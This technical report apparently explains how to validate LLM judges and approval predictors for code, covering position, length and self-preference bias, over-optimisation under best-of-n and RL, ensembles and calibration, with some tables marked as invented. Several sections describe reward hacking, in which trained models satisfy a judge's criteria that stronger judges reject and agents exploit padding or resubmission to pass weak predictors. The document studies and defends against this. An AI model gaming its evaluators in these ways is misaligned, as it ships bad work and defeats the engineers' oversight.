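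In the 21-judge study, Norman and colleagues measured leans on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned by 0.125, so models from the same company can differ a lot. The team had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038). The other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, leaned by 0.083 and 0.094, but the team had turned off their reasoning to keep the comparison fair.

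These leans are hard to reconcile with the study's flip rates. If a judge never calls a tie, its lean cannot exceed half its flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's lean would require a flip rate of at least 38%, but its reported rate is 19%, and 9 of the 17 judges with both figures have leans above this limit. The two figures come from separate runs, which may explain some of the mismatch. Ties may explain more, because if a judge calls 10% of pairs ties and the analyst leaves them in the total, first place wins only 45% of the time without any bias. The leans are probably good enough to show which judges need checking, but not to compare judges precisely.

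Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two most repeatable judges, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.992 and 0.988 across repeated runs on the same pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1, so repeatability is no evidence that the verdicts are valid. The study also ran the judges at temperature 0, which makes repeatability easy to achieve because it removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

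Flip rates depend on how hard the pairs are. The average rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 2%. A company should therefore run the test on pairs of fixes from its own pipeline.

One shortcut for testing position bias is to show a judge two identical answers, but this can miss a bias that appears only when two different answers are close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used this test on five models and found almost no position bias, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the judges could call a tie, which is the obvious verdict on identical answers.

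### Length

Verbosity bias means favouring an answer because it is longer. Two 2026 studies measured it on five of the same models and got very different results.

Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in answer length with each judge's verdict on the ordinary answer pairs in MT-Bench. No judge's correlation reached 0.011, so they conclude that length bias is now small, at least with their prompt.

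Soumik built pairs of answers to test for length bias. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add words but no facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The judge's lean toward length is the share of pairs on which it picks the longer answer minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a copy of the full one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer really was better.

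| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Lean towards the longer answer (Soumik) | Full answer preferred to cut one (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro look unbiased in the first column and strongly biased in the second. The main difference is that the ordinary answers in the first column vary in quality as well as length. If the longer answers in a sample tend to ramble, a judge that favors length but penalizes rambling could show no correlation. If they tend to be more complete, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation. Padding lengthens an answer without adding information, so a preference for the padded version is much harder to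 explain by quality.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so one possible cause is that the analysis used the first order's length difference for both orders, even though the verdict switched places in the second. Any length preference would then cancel out. This is a guess, but the individual verdicts could confirm it.

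For an approval predictor, the padding test is a better choice than the correlation. A company needs to know whether a change it would otherwise refuse can pass because its author added text, especially if the agents might learn to exploit this. The correlation measures only whether longer answers tended to win in a particular set.

Soumik's version of the test used 50 pairs, so the margin of error on each lean can be as large as ±0.28, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by true length, but they are not examples of padding. A company can build a better test by copying its own code changes, adding comments that restate what the code does, and asking an engineer to confirm that nothing else is different.

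### Self-preference

A judge may rank its own answers first because it is biased or because they are the best, so the share of comparisons in which it prefers them does not show which reason applies.

One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four families answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is

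average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

If the other models rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 3, the bias is 1.2 places. The overall average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

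Part of the 1.22 comes from the other judges' bias. If every judge moves its own answer up by x places, it pushes the other seven down by x/7 on average. The measure then equals x + x/7, so x is about 1.07.

A larger problem is that a model uses the same learned information to write answers and to judge them. If it has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, it will make that claim in its own answers and approve the claim when judging answers. The ranking test counts this approval as self-preference, even though it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

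An evaluator can separate self-preference from the judge's difficulty with hard questions by keeping the judge fixed and changing who wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They measured how strongly the judge favoured its own worse answer, then did the same with another model's worse answer to the same question. On one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39% chance of winning and other models' worse answers 32%. The 7-point difference is self-preference, and the remaining 32 points come from the judge's difficulty with these questions.

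The team applied this correction to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. The correction accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported. The remainder was larger for some of the stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and Qwen2.5 72B by 10 points on a coding test. But the coding figure is based on 45 questions, and all of these models are now old. Also, on open-ended tasks, other models labelled which answer was worse.

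*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a simpler correction, subtracting a trusted reference score from the score the judge gives its own answer. This removes the effect of real quality, but not that of hard questions.

The evaluator can also change only the label, keeping the judge and the answer fixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the models gave their own selections no extra credit (0.003 points). This estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With them included, the simplest statistical model showed a bias of 0.18 points,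 but the bias disappeared when the analysis let it vary by judge.

Judges scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher on average when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of whether the label was true. All ten judges showed the effect.

When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the real model names, self-preference instead fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not affect a model in the same way as the words "your own", and it may also carry a reputation. For the code pipeline, removing both kinds of label is safest. Coding agents often sign their changes, so the company should strip these signatures before the changes reach the predictor.

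### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

Even with every signature removed, a predictor may overlook the faults that its own model tends to produce. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on code. A judge read each program and decided whether it would pass each hidden test, and the researchers ran the tests to get the right answers. They then divided the rate at which the judge missed failures in its own programs by the average rate at which it missed failures in programs by unrelated models.

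GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss its own failures as those of unrelated models. This ratio was 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several others.

The ratio does not prove that GPT-5 recognises its own code, because its failures are probably subtler than those of weaker models and any judge might miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio itself compares different failures. Either way, the company's validation sample can understate how often its predictor will miss bad changes. Suppose its predictor misses 1% of other agents' bad changes and 20% of those written by its own model. In a validation sample with 90 bad changes from other agents and 10 from its own model, the expected miss rate is 2.9%. If the company then uses that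 model to write everything, the miss rate becomes 20%.

Using a judge from another company may not remove self-preference bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. It measured similarity with κ_p, which applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but defines chance agreement as how often independent models with the same accuracies as those two would choose the same option. (The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.) If two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 2.8%. If they actually choose the same answer on 60% of the questions, κ_p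 is (0.60 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.45.

Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

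This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. A plausible mechanism is that a judge without the correct answer relies on what it learned in training, so it will accept an error that it would have made itself.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If that trend has continued since 2025, using another developer's model as the predictor gives less protection than it used to. The company can check this directly by computing the predictor's miss rate for each agent that writes code.

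### Biases that reviewers share

A bias that the predictor shares with reviewers raises their agreement, as other shared mistakes do. If polished descriptions sway both, a company that picks the predictor with the highest agreement may pick a biased one.

The company can run the same test on reviewers to find out whether they share a bias. An engineer would recognise a change they had already reviewed, so half of the reviewers should get the plain copy and the other half the polished one.

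Soumik ran a similar test for formatting, in which judges compared answers in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. The lean towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. People therefore seem not to share most of this bias. But one of the two people was Soumik, and the judges' preference was strongest for technical answers, where headings and code blocks may help the reader.

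Comparing the predictor with reviewers on the affected changes can reveal a bias that only the predictor has. If reviewers share the bias, the company needs a more trusted reference than their verdicts. Self-preference mostly affects the predictor, because human reviewers did not write the model's answers. People have a version of it too. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer candidates whose knowledge and skills resemble their own.

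### What the remedies achieve

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik compared this with two other approaches on 400 MT-Bench pairs. One was a rubric that asked for separate scores on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The other combined the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping.

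| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Combined | Length lean, plain prompt | Length lean, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
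| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Order swapping raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the judges calling more ties. Humans called 24% of these pairs ties, while every judge but Claude called only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, a tie is always wrong. Swapping lowered GPT-4o's agreement there from 73% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84% to 76%. A company choosing between two fixes would do better to send pairs with conflicting verdicts to an engineer than to count them as ties.

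Rubrics changed agreement on MT-Bench only slightly, by between −1 and +2.2 points. They also don't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found it with and without their rubric, and Pombal and colleagues found it even with hidden tests, which are about as objective as criteria can be.

The combined method raised agreement for four of the five judges, with Claude gaining the most at 11.5 points. The preference for longer answers also rose for those four judges. With only 50 pairs per figure, each shift is weak evidence on its own, but the results don't suggest that better agreement came with less length bias. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

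Length can also be adjusted for afterwards, a method that Dubois and colleagues introduced for the AlpacaEval benchmark in 2024. The analyst models the log-odds that A beats B as

q + b × (length of A − length of B),

and then predicts the result with the lengths set equal. If agent X wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds are 0.41. If its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the adjusted figure is 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. The difficulty is estimating b. In ordinary answers, extra length often comes with extra substance, so the adjustment can remove credit that an agent earned. Estimating b from padded copies avoids this.

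Mixed panels dilute self-preference. If the eight judges in the medical study had averaged their ranks, the model that wrote an answer would have moved it only 1.22 / 8 = 0.15 places from the other judges' average. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families. The panel was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though still some. Including good judges mattered more than including many families.

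As with human reviewers, a majority vote helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of bad changes, a majority vote misses about 10% when their misses are independent, but 13% when half of each judge's misses are on changes that all three miss. If the three judges miss exactly the same changes, the majority vote misses 20%, the same as one judge, and the company pays three times as much.

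### Testing a predictor that judges one item at a time

In the pipeline, the predictor usually accepts or refuses a single change. The position test does not apply in that case, because there is no second answer to swap. A weaker test is to shuffle the files in the change or the criteria in the prompt, since neither order should affect the verdict.

The length test is easy to adapt to an approval predictor. Suppose the company pads 200 changes with redundant comments, and the predictor switches from refusing to accepting on 14 of them and from accepting to refusing on 4. The acceptance rate has risen by five percentage points. If padding had no effect, those 18 switches would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The company should also run the unpadded changes twice to learn how many verdicts change without padding.

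Comments can bias a judge through what they claim, as well as by adding length. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges that decide whether a program is correct, in five programming languages. Longer variable names, appeals to authority and comments asserting that the code was right all made the judges more likely to pass it, whether or not it was correct. Every judge was susceptible, and larger models were not reliably less so. A company can run the same tests, changing one feature at a time.

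Two of the self-preference tests also work on single items. The company can switch the label on a change, or compare the predictor's verdict with those of judges from other families on the same change. To adapt the test with equally bad answers, the company can collect tasks that both the predictor's own model and another agent got wrong, and compare how often the predictor accepts the faulty changes from each. Self-preference seems to be weaker on single items. Pombal and colleagues found it significantly more severe when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one.

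A predictor could pass most of these tests by giving every change the same verdict. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, a benchmark for judges of answers about images, therefore pair two requirements. The score should hold steady when an edit is irrelevant, and it should fall when an edit destroys the basis for the answer. For scores from 1 to 10, a drop from y to z after a destructive edit earns

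(y − z) / (y − 1),

so falling from 8 to 2 earns 6/7, or 0.86, and not falling at all earns 0. GPT-5.1 was steady under irrelevant edits, scoring 0.87 to 0.96 on a similar scale where 1 means no movement. But when the researchers removed both the question and the image, leaving an answer to nothing, it earned only 0.20. Gemini 3 Pro earned 0.99. For code, the company can pair each padded copy with one that has an essential line deleted, and require the predictor to ignore the padding and refuse the broken copy.

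## Checking agreement on outputs chosen to win approval

A predictor that agrees with engineers on ordinary code changes can still be wrong about many of the changes it scores highest. This becomes a problem when a company selects changes by their scores or trains an agent to raise those scores. Both kinds of selection pressure favor changes that the predictor is especially likely to overrate.

For example, an agent might write 100 versions of a fix so that the company can keep the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. The company might also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent so that its changes score higher.

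Selection pressure can also arise by accident, such as when an agent is allowed to revise a refused change and resubmit it. If the predictor's miss rate is 20% and its verdicts on the versions are independent, a bad change has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of being approved within five attempts. Verdicts on similar versions probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20% unless the predictor gave every version the same verdict.

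### The best of 100 versions

In the simplest model, a version's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the company draws two versions at random, the score picks the better one 75% of the time. The difference in score has a correlation of 1/√2 with the difference in quality, and two normal quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

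1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 1/2 + 1/4.

Now suppose the company keeps the highest-scoring of 100 versions. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The score has variance 2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of this apparent gain is error, and the winner's quality averages only 1.77.

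| Versions per task | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality if selection were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Agreement is also lower among the winners. If engineers compare the winning fixes for two different bugs, the fix they prefer has the higher score only about 63% of the time, compared with 75% for random pairs scored by the same predictor. The winners' scores are close together, so errors more often determine which fix scores higher.

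Selection is still worthwhile in this model, since the winner's quality keeps rising. The company could correct the scores by halving them, which would leave the ranking unchanged. But it would have to know that half is the right fraction, and that fraction would have to hold for very high scores as well as ordinary ones. An error that is the same for every version does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the outputs that selection favours.

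### Over-optimisation of reward models

True quality can fall while the predictor's score keeps rising if selection is strong enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

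The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For 100 versions d is 1.9, and for 60,000 it is 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

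Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, because in the model above expected quality is always half the score, so it rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection picks out answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher even past the point where length helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in statistical terms. A reward model is fitted to one distribution of outputs, and as training changes the outputs, that fit stops being the best one, even with unlimited data from the original distribution.

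Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping earlier. The experiments used GPT-3-era models, and the gold model's mistakes counted as true quality. Gao and colleagues note that real training has another source of error because people's labels may not match what they want.

### Accuracy and results after selection

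A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which reward models mostly have to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tasks. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is good evidence that more accurate reward models select better from a small number of candidates, but it does not show that any of the models predicts approval correctly.

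The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. The least accurate gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which found that the spread of the scores also matters. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them almost the same provides little signal for training.

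Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found a similar problem with code. They trained models to predict whether an agent's attempt to fix a software issue would pass hidden tests. Two of these models improved best-of-n results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the first led to steady improvement while the second made training collapse. The first was better at telling successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were closer to the true success rates. With only one such pair, it is hard to know which difference mattered more.

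Shum and colleagues also saw over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Models trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse attempts as the number of attempts grew towards 32. With more attempts, there is a greater chance that a failed one gets a mistakenly high score, and one such score is enough for it to be chosen.

Overall agreement can also hide a weak ability to choose between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. This method found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

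Most of the variation in the reference scores (81%) was between prompts, so a judge could get a decent correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which answer was better achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for scoring the answers separately. The pairs included 500 easy controls, which inflated both figures.

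A code predictor could have the same weakness. If it learns that engineers usually accept documentation changes and often refuse database changes, it will agree with them fairly well on a mixed sample. But this doesn't help it choose among ten fixes for one bug, so a company that wants to use it that way should measure agreement among outputs for the same task.

### Training against a language-model judge

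In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared agreement before training with what happened during training. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a language-model judge to check each answer against written criteria. A panel of three stronger judges checked the same answers but played no part in training. On answers the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in each subject.

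At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Some of the rise might occur because a model that stops improving meets fewer new criteria, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits even if they are no more common. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest a real decline. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

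Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria can leave out things that matter, even with a stronger training judge. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges assessing overall quality without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If a company's criteria for code omit readability, it could get changes that meet every criterion but that its engineers dislike.

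In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked their model every 20 training steps with a second, stronger judge, using questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the second judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

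We can learn little from the size of the gap between two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so Yang and colleagues treat that divergence as the warning sign. They acknowledge that the second judge's errors could also change as the answers change.

Over-optimisation does not always occur. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, as measured on 25,600 answers with an answer key. The selection pressure may have been mild, though, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers that training compared, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing for the reward to select.

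### Validating on selected changes

A company that plans to select changes by score should test the predictor on changes it has already selected that way, at several strengths of selection. For best-of-n sampling, it can do the following:

1. Draw 200 tasks from the pipeline, have the agent write 256 versions of each change, and score them all.
2. For each task, keep the first version and the highest-scoring of the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256.
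3. Mix these changes together and have engineers judge them without seeing the scores or the strength of selection.
4. Plot the average predicted approval and the actual approval at each strength.
5. Stop increasing selection where the two curves part.

Each time the number of versions quadruples, the previous winner has a one-in-four chance of winning again. The engineers therefore have about 800 different changes to judge instead of 1,000, which takes 267 hours at twenty minutes each with one reviewer per change. The results might look like these invented ones:

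| Versions per task | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 88% | 86% |
| 16 | 93% | 88% |
| 64 | 96% | 87% |
| 256 | 98% | 82% |

With 200 changes per row, the margin of error on actual approval is about 5 percentage points. The predictions are consistent with actual approval at 4 versions, doubtful at 16 and clearly too high at 64. An ordinary validation sample would have covered only the first row.

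The curves can diverge before actual approval starts to fall. In the model with independent errors, any selection makes the score overstate quality, but quality never falls. If the predictor merges changes automatically, the company should stop at 4 versions, because beyond that it no longer knows how many bad changes to expect. If an engineer reviews every winner anyway, using 16 versions may be harmless, although this sample is too small to show that 16 is better than 4.

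For reinforcement learning, the company can save copies of the agent during training and test changes from each copy. The results don't apply to stronger selection than the company tested, or to a different agent.

### Retraining on new labels

The engineers' verdicts on selected changes are also useful training data, because they cover the kinds of change on which the predictor was overconfident. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling a language model's latest outputs, retraining the reward model and training the language model again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. They used small models and simulated the human labels with a larger reward model.

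More labels of the ordinary kind have limited value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from selection that grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the strength of selection, about ln n − 1 for the best of n. When labels are the limit, doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 4%. When K is the limit, more labels don't raise it at all.

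In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for their smallest model. A version without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both versions have steeply diminishing returns. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. The result also assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, so labels on the winning outputs may be more useful.

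If engineers overlook the same faults as the predictor, their new verdicts will teach it to keep accepting them.

### Combining several predictors

An ensemble averages the scores of several predictors, so that an output has to impress more than one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for how much error remains. If J predictors each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

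σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Putting this into the best-of-100 model gives the following results.

| Predictors | Winner's average quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, independent errors | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Five predictors remove most of the overstatement if their errors are independent, but only a third of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and adding more predictors then barely helps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because their members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training.

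Disagreement among the predictors can warn of some errors, but Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the predictors share. If every predictor rates a change two points too high, the scores look exactly as they would if the change were two points better. Finding the error requires an outside reference, such as an engineer's verdict. Random error in that reference looks like an error shared by all the predictors, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two references with independent errors.

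### Keeping a separate predictor for auditing

The company can also keep one predictor out of selection and training and use it only to check the results. This is cheaper than asking engineers at every step. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the second judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for every reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends watching for changes in the score distribution and examining outputs with unusually high rewards but little independent support.

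An auditing predictor can detect errors specific to the predictor used for selection. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising for one reward model did not necessarily improve the score from another, even when both had learned from the same data. But if both predictors learned the same mistake, their scores will rise together and the audit will miss it.

The auditing predictor also loses its independence if the company keeps acting on its scores. A training run of 600 steps with a check every 20 steps produces 30 versions of the agent, and picking the one with the best audit score also selects for the predictor's errors. Engineers should judge a fresh sample of changes from the chosen version before the company relies on that version's audit score.

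## Checking confidence scores and sending doubtful cases to people

A company can use its predictor to decide high-confidence cases and have engineers review the rest. This works only if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that at every score, the predicted probability of approval matches the share of changes that reviewers approve. For example, reviewers should approve about 80% of the changes given a 0.8 probability of approval.

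A predictor can be calibrated without being useful. If reviewers approve 95% of all changes, a predictor that gives every change 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the changes they approve from the ones they reject. A predictor can also rank every change correctly while all its probabilities are wrong.

Many studies measure confidence in the verdict instead of the probability of approval. A predictor that gives a change a 0.05 probability of approval is 95% confident in refusing it.

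### Calibration when reviewers disagree

Suppose a company's engineers would split 60–40 in favour of each of 100 changes, and the predictor gives each change 0.6. If one randomly chosen engineer reviews each change, about 60 pass, and the predictor looks calibrated. If three randomly chosen engineers decide each change by majority vote, about 65 pass. If all the engineers vote, all 100 pass, and the 0.6 looks 40 points too low even though it equals the share of engineers who would approve each change.

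*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that the usual calibration measures are misleading for classifiers in general when people disagree about the right label. A model that predicted the exact human split on every item would always pick the majority answer, but these measures would rate it as badly miscalibrated. To score well, it would have to stop predicting the split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) therefore trains automated raters to match the distribution of human preferences instead of a single correct label.

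The majority verdict is still a reasonable target for a company that decides by vote. The score should then be the probability that the majority approves, which in this example is 0.65 for a panel of three. If a company has one engineer review each change, one verdict per change from a randomly assigned reviewer is enough to check calibration, because differences between reviewers average out over many changes.

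### Reliability tables and summary scores

A reliability table groups changes by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that reviewers approved. This one shows invented results for 1,000 changes from a new coding agent.

| Predicted probability | Changes | Average prediction | Approved | Share approved | Prediction minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
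| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 170 | 85% | +10 points |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 255 | 85% | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 213 | 71% | −1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 52 | 52% | −2 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 20% | 0 |

In the top row, the predictor's average confidence was 95%, but reviewers approved only 170 of the 200 changes, or 85%, so its confidence was 10 points too high. Reviewers refused 30 changes, while 95% confidence implied 10 refusals. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from about 79% to 89%.

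Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of the gaps, weighting each row by its share of the changes:

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.5 points.

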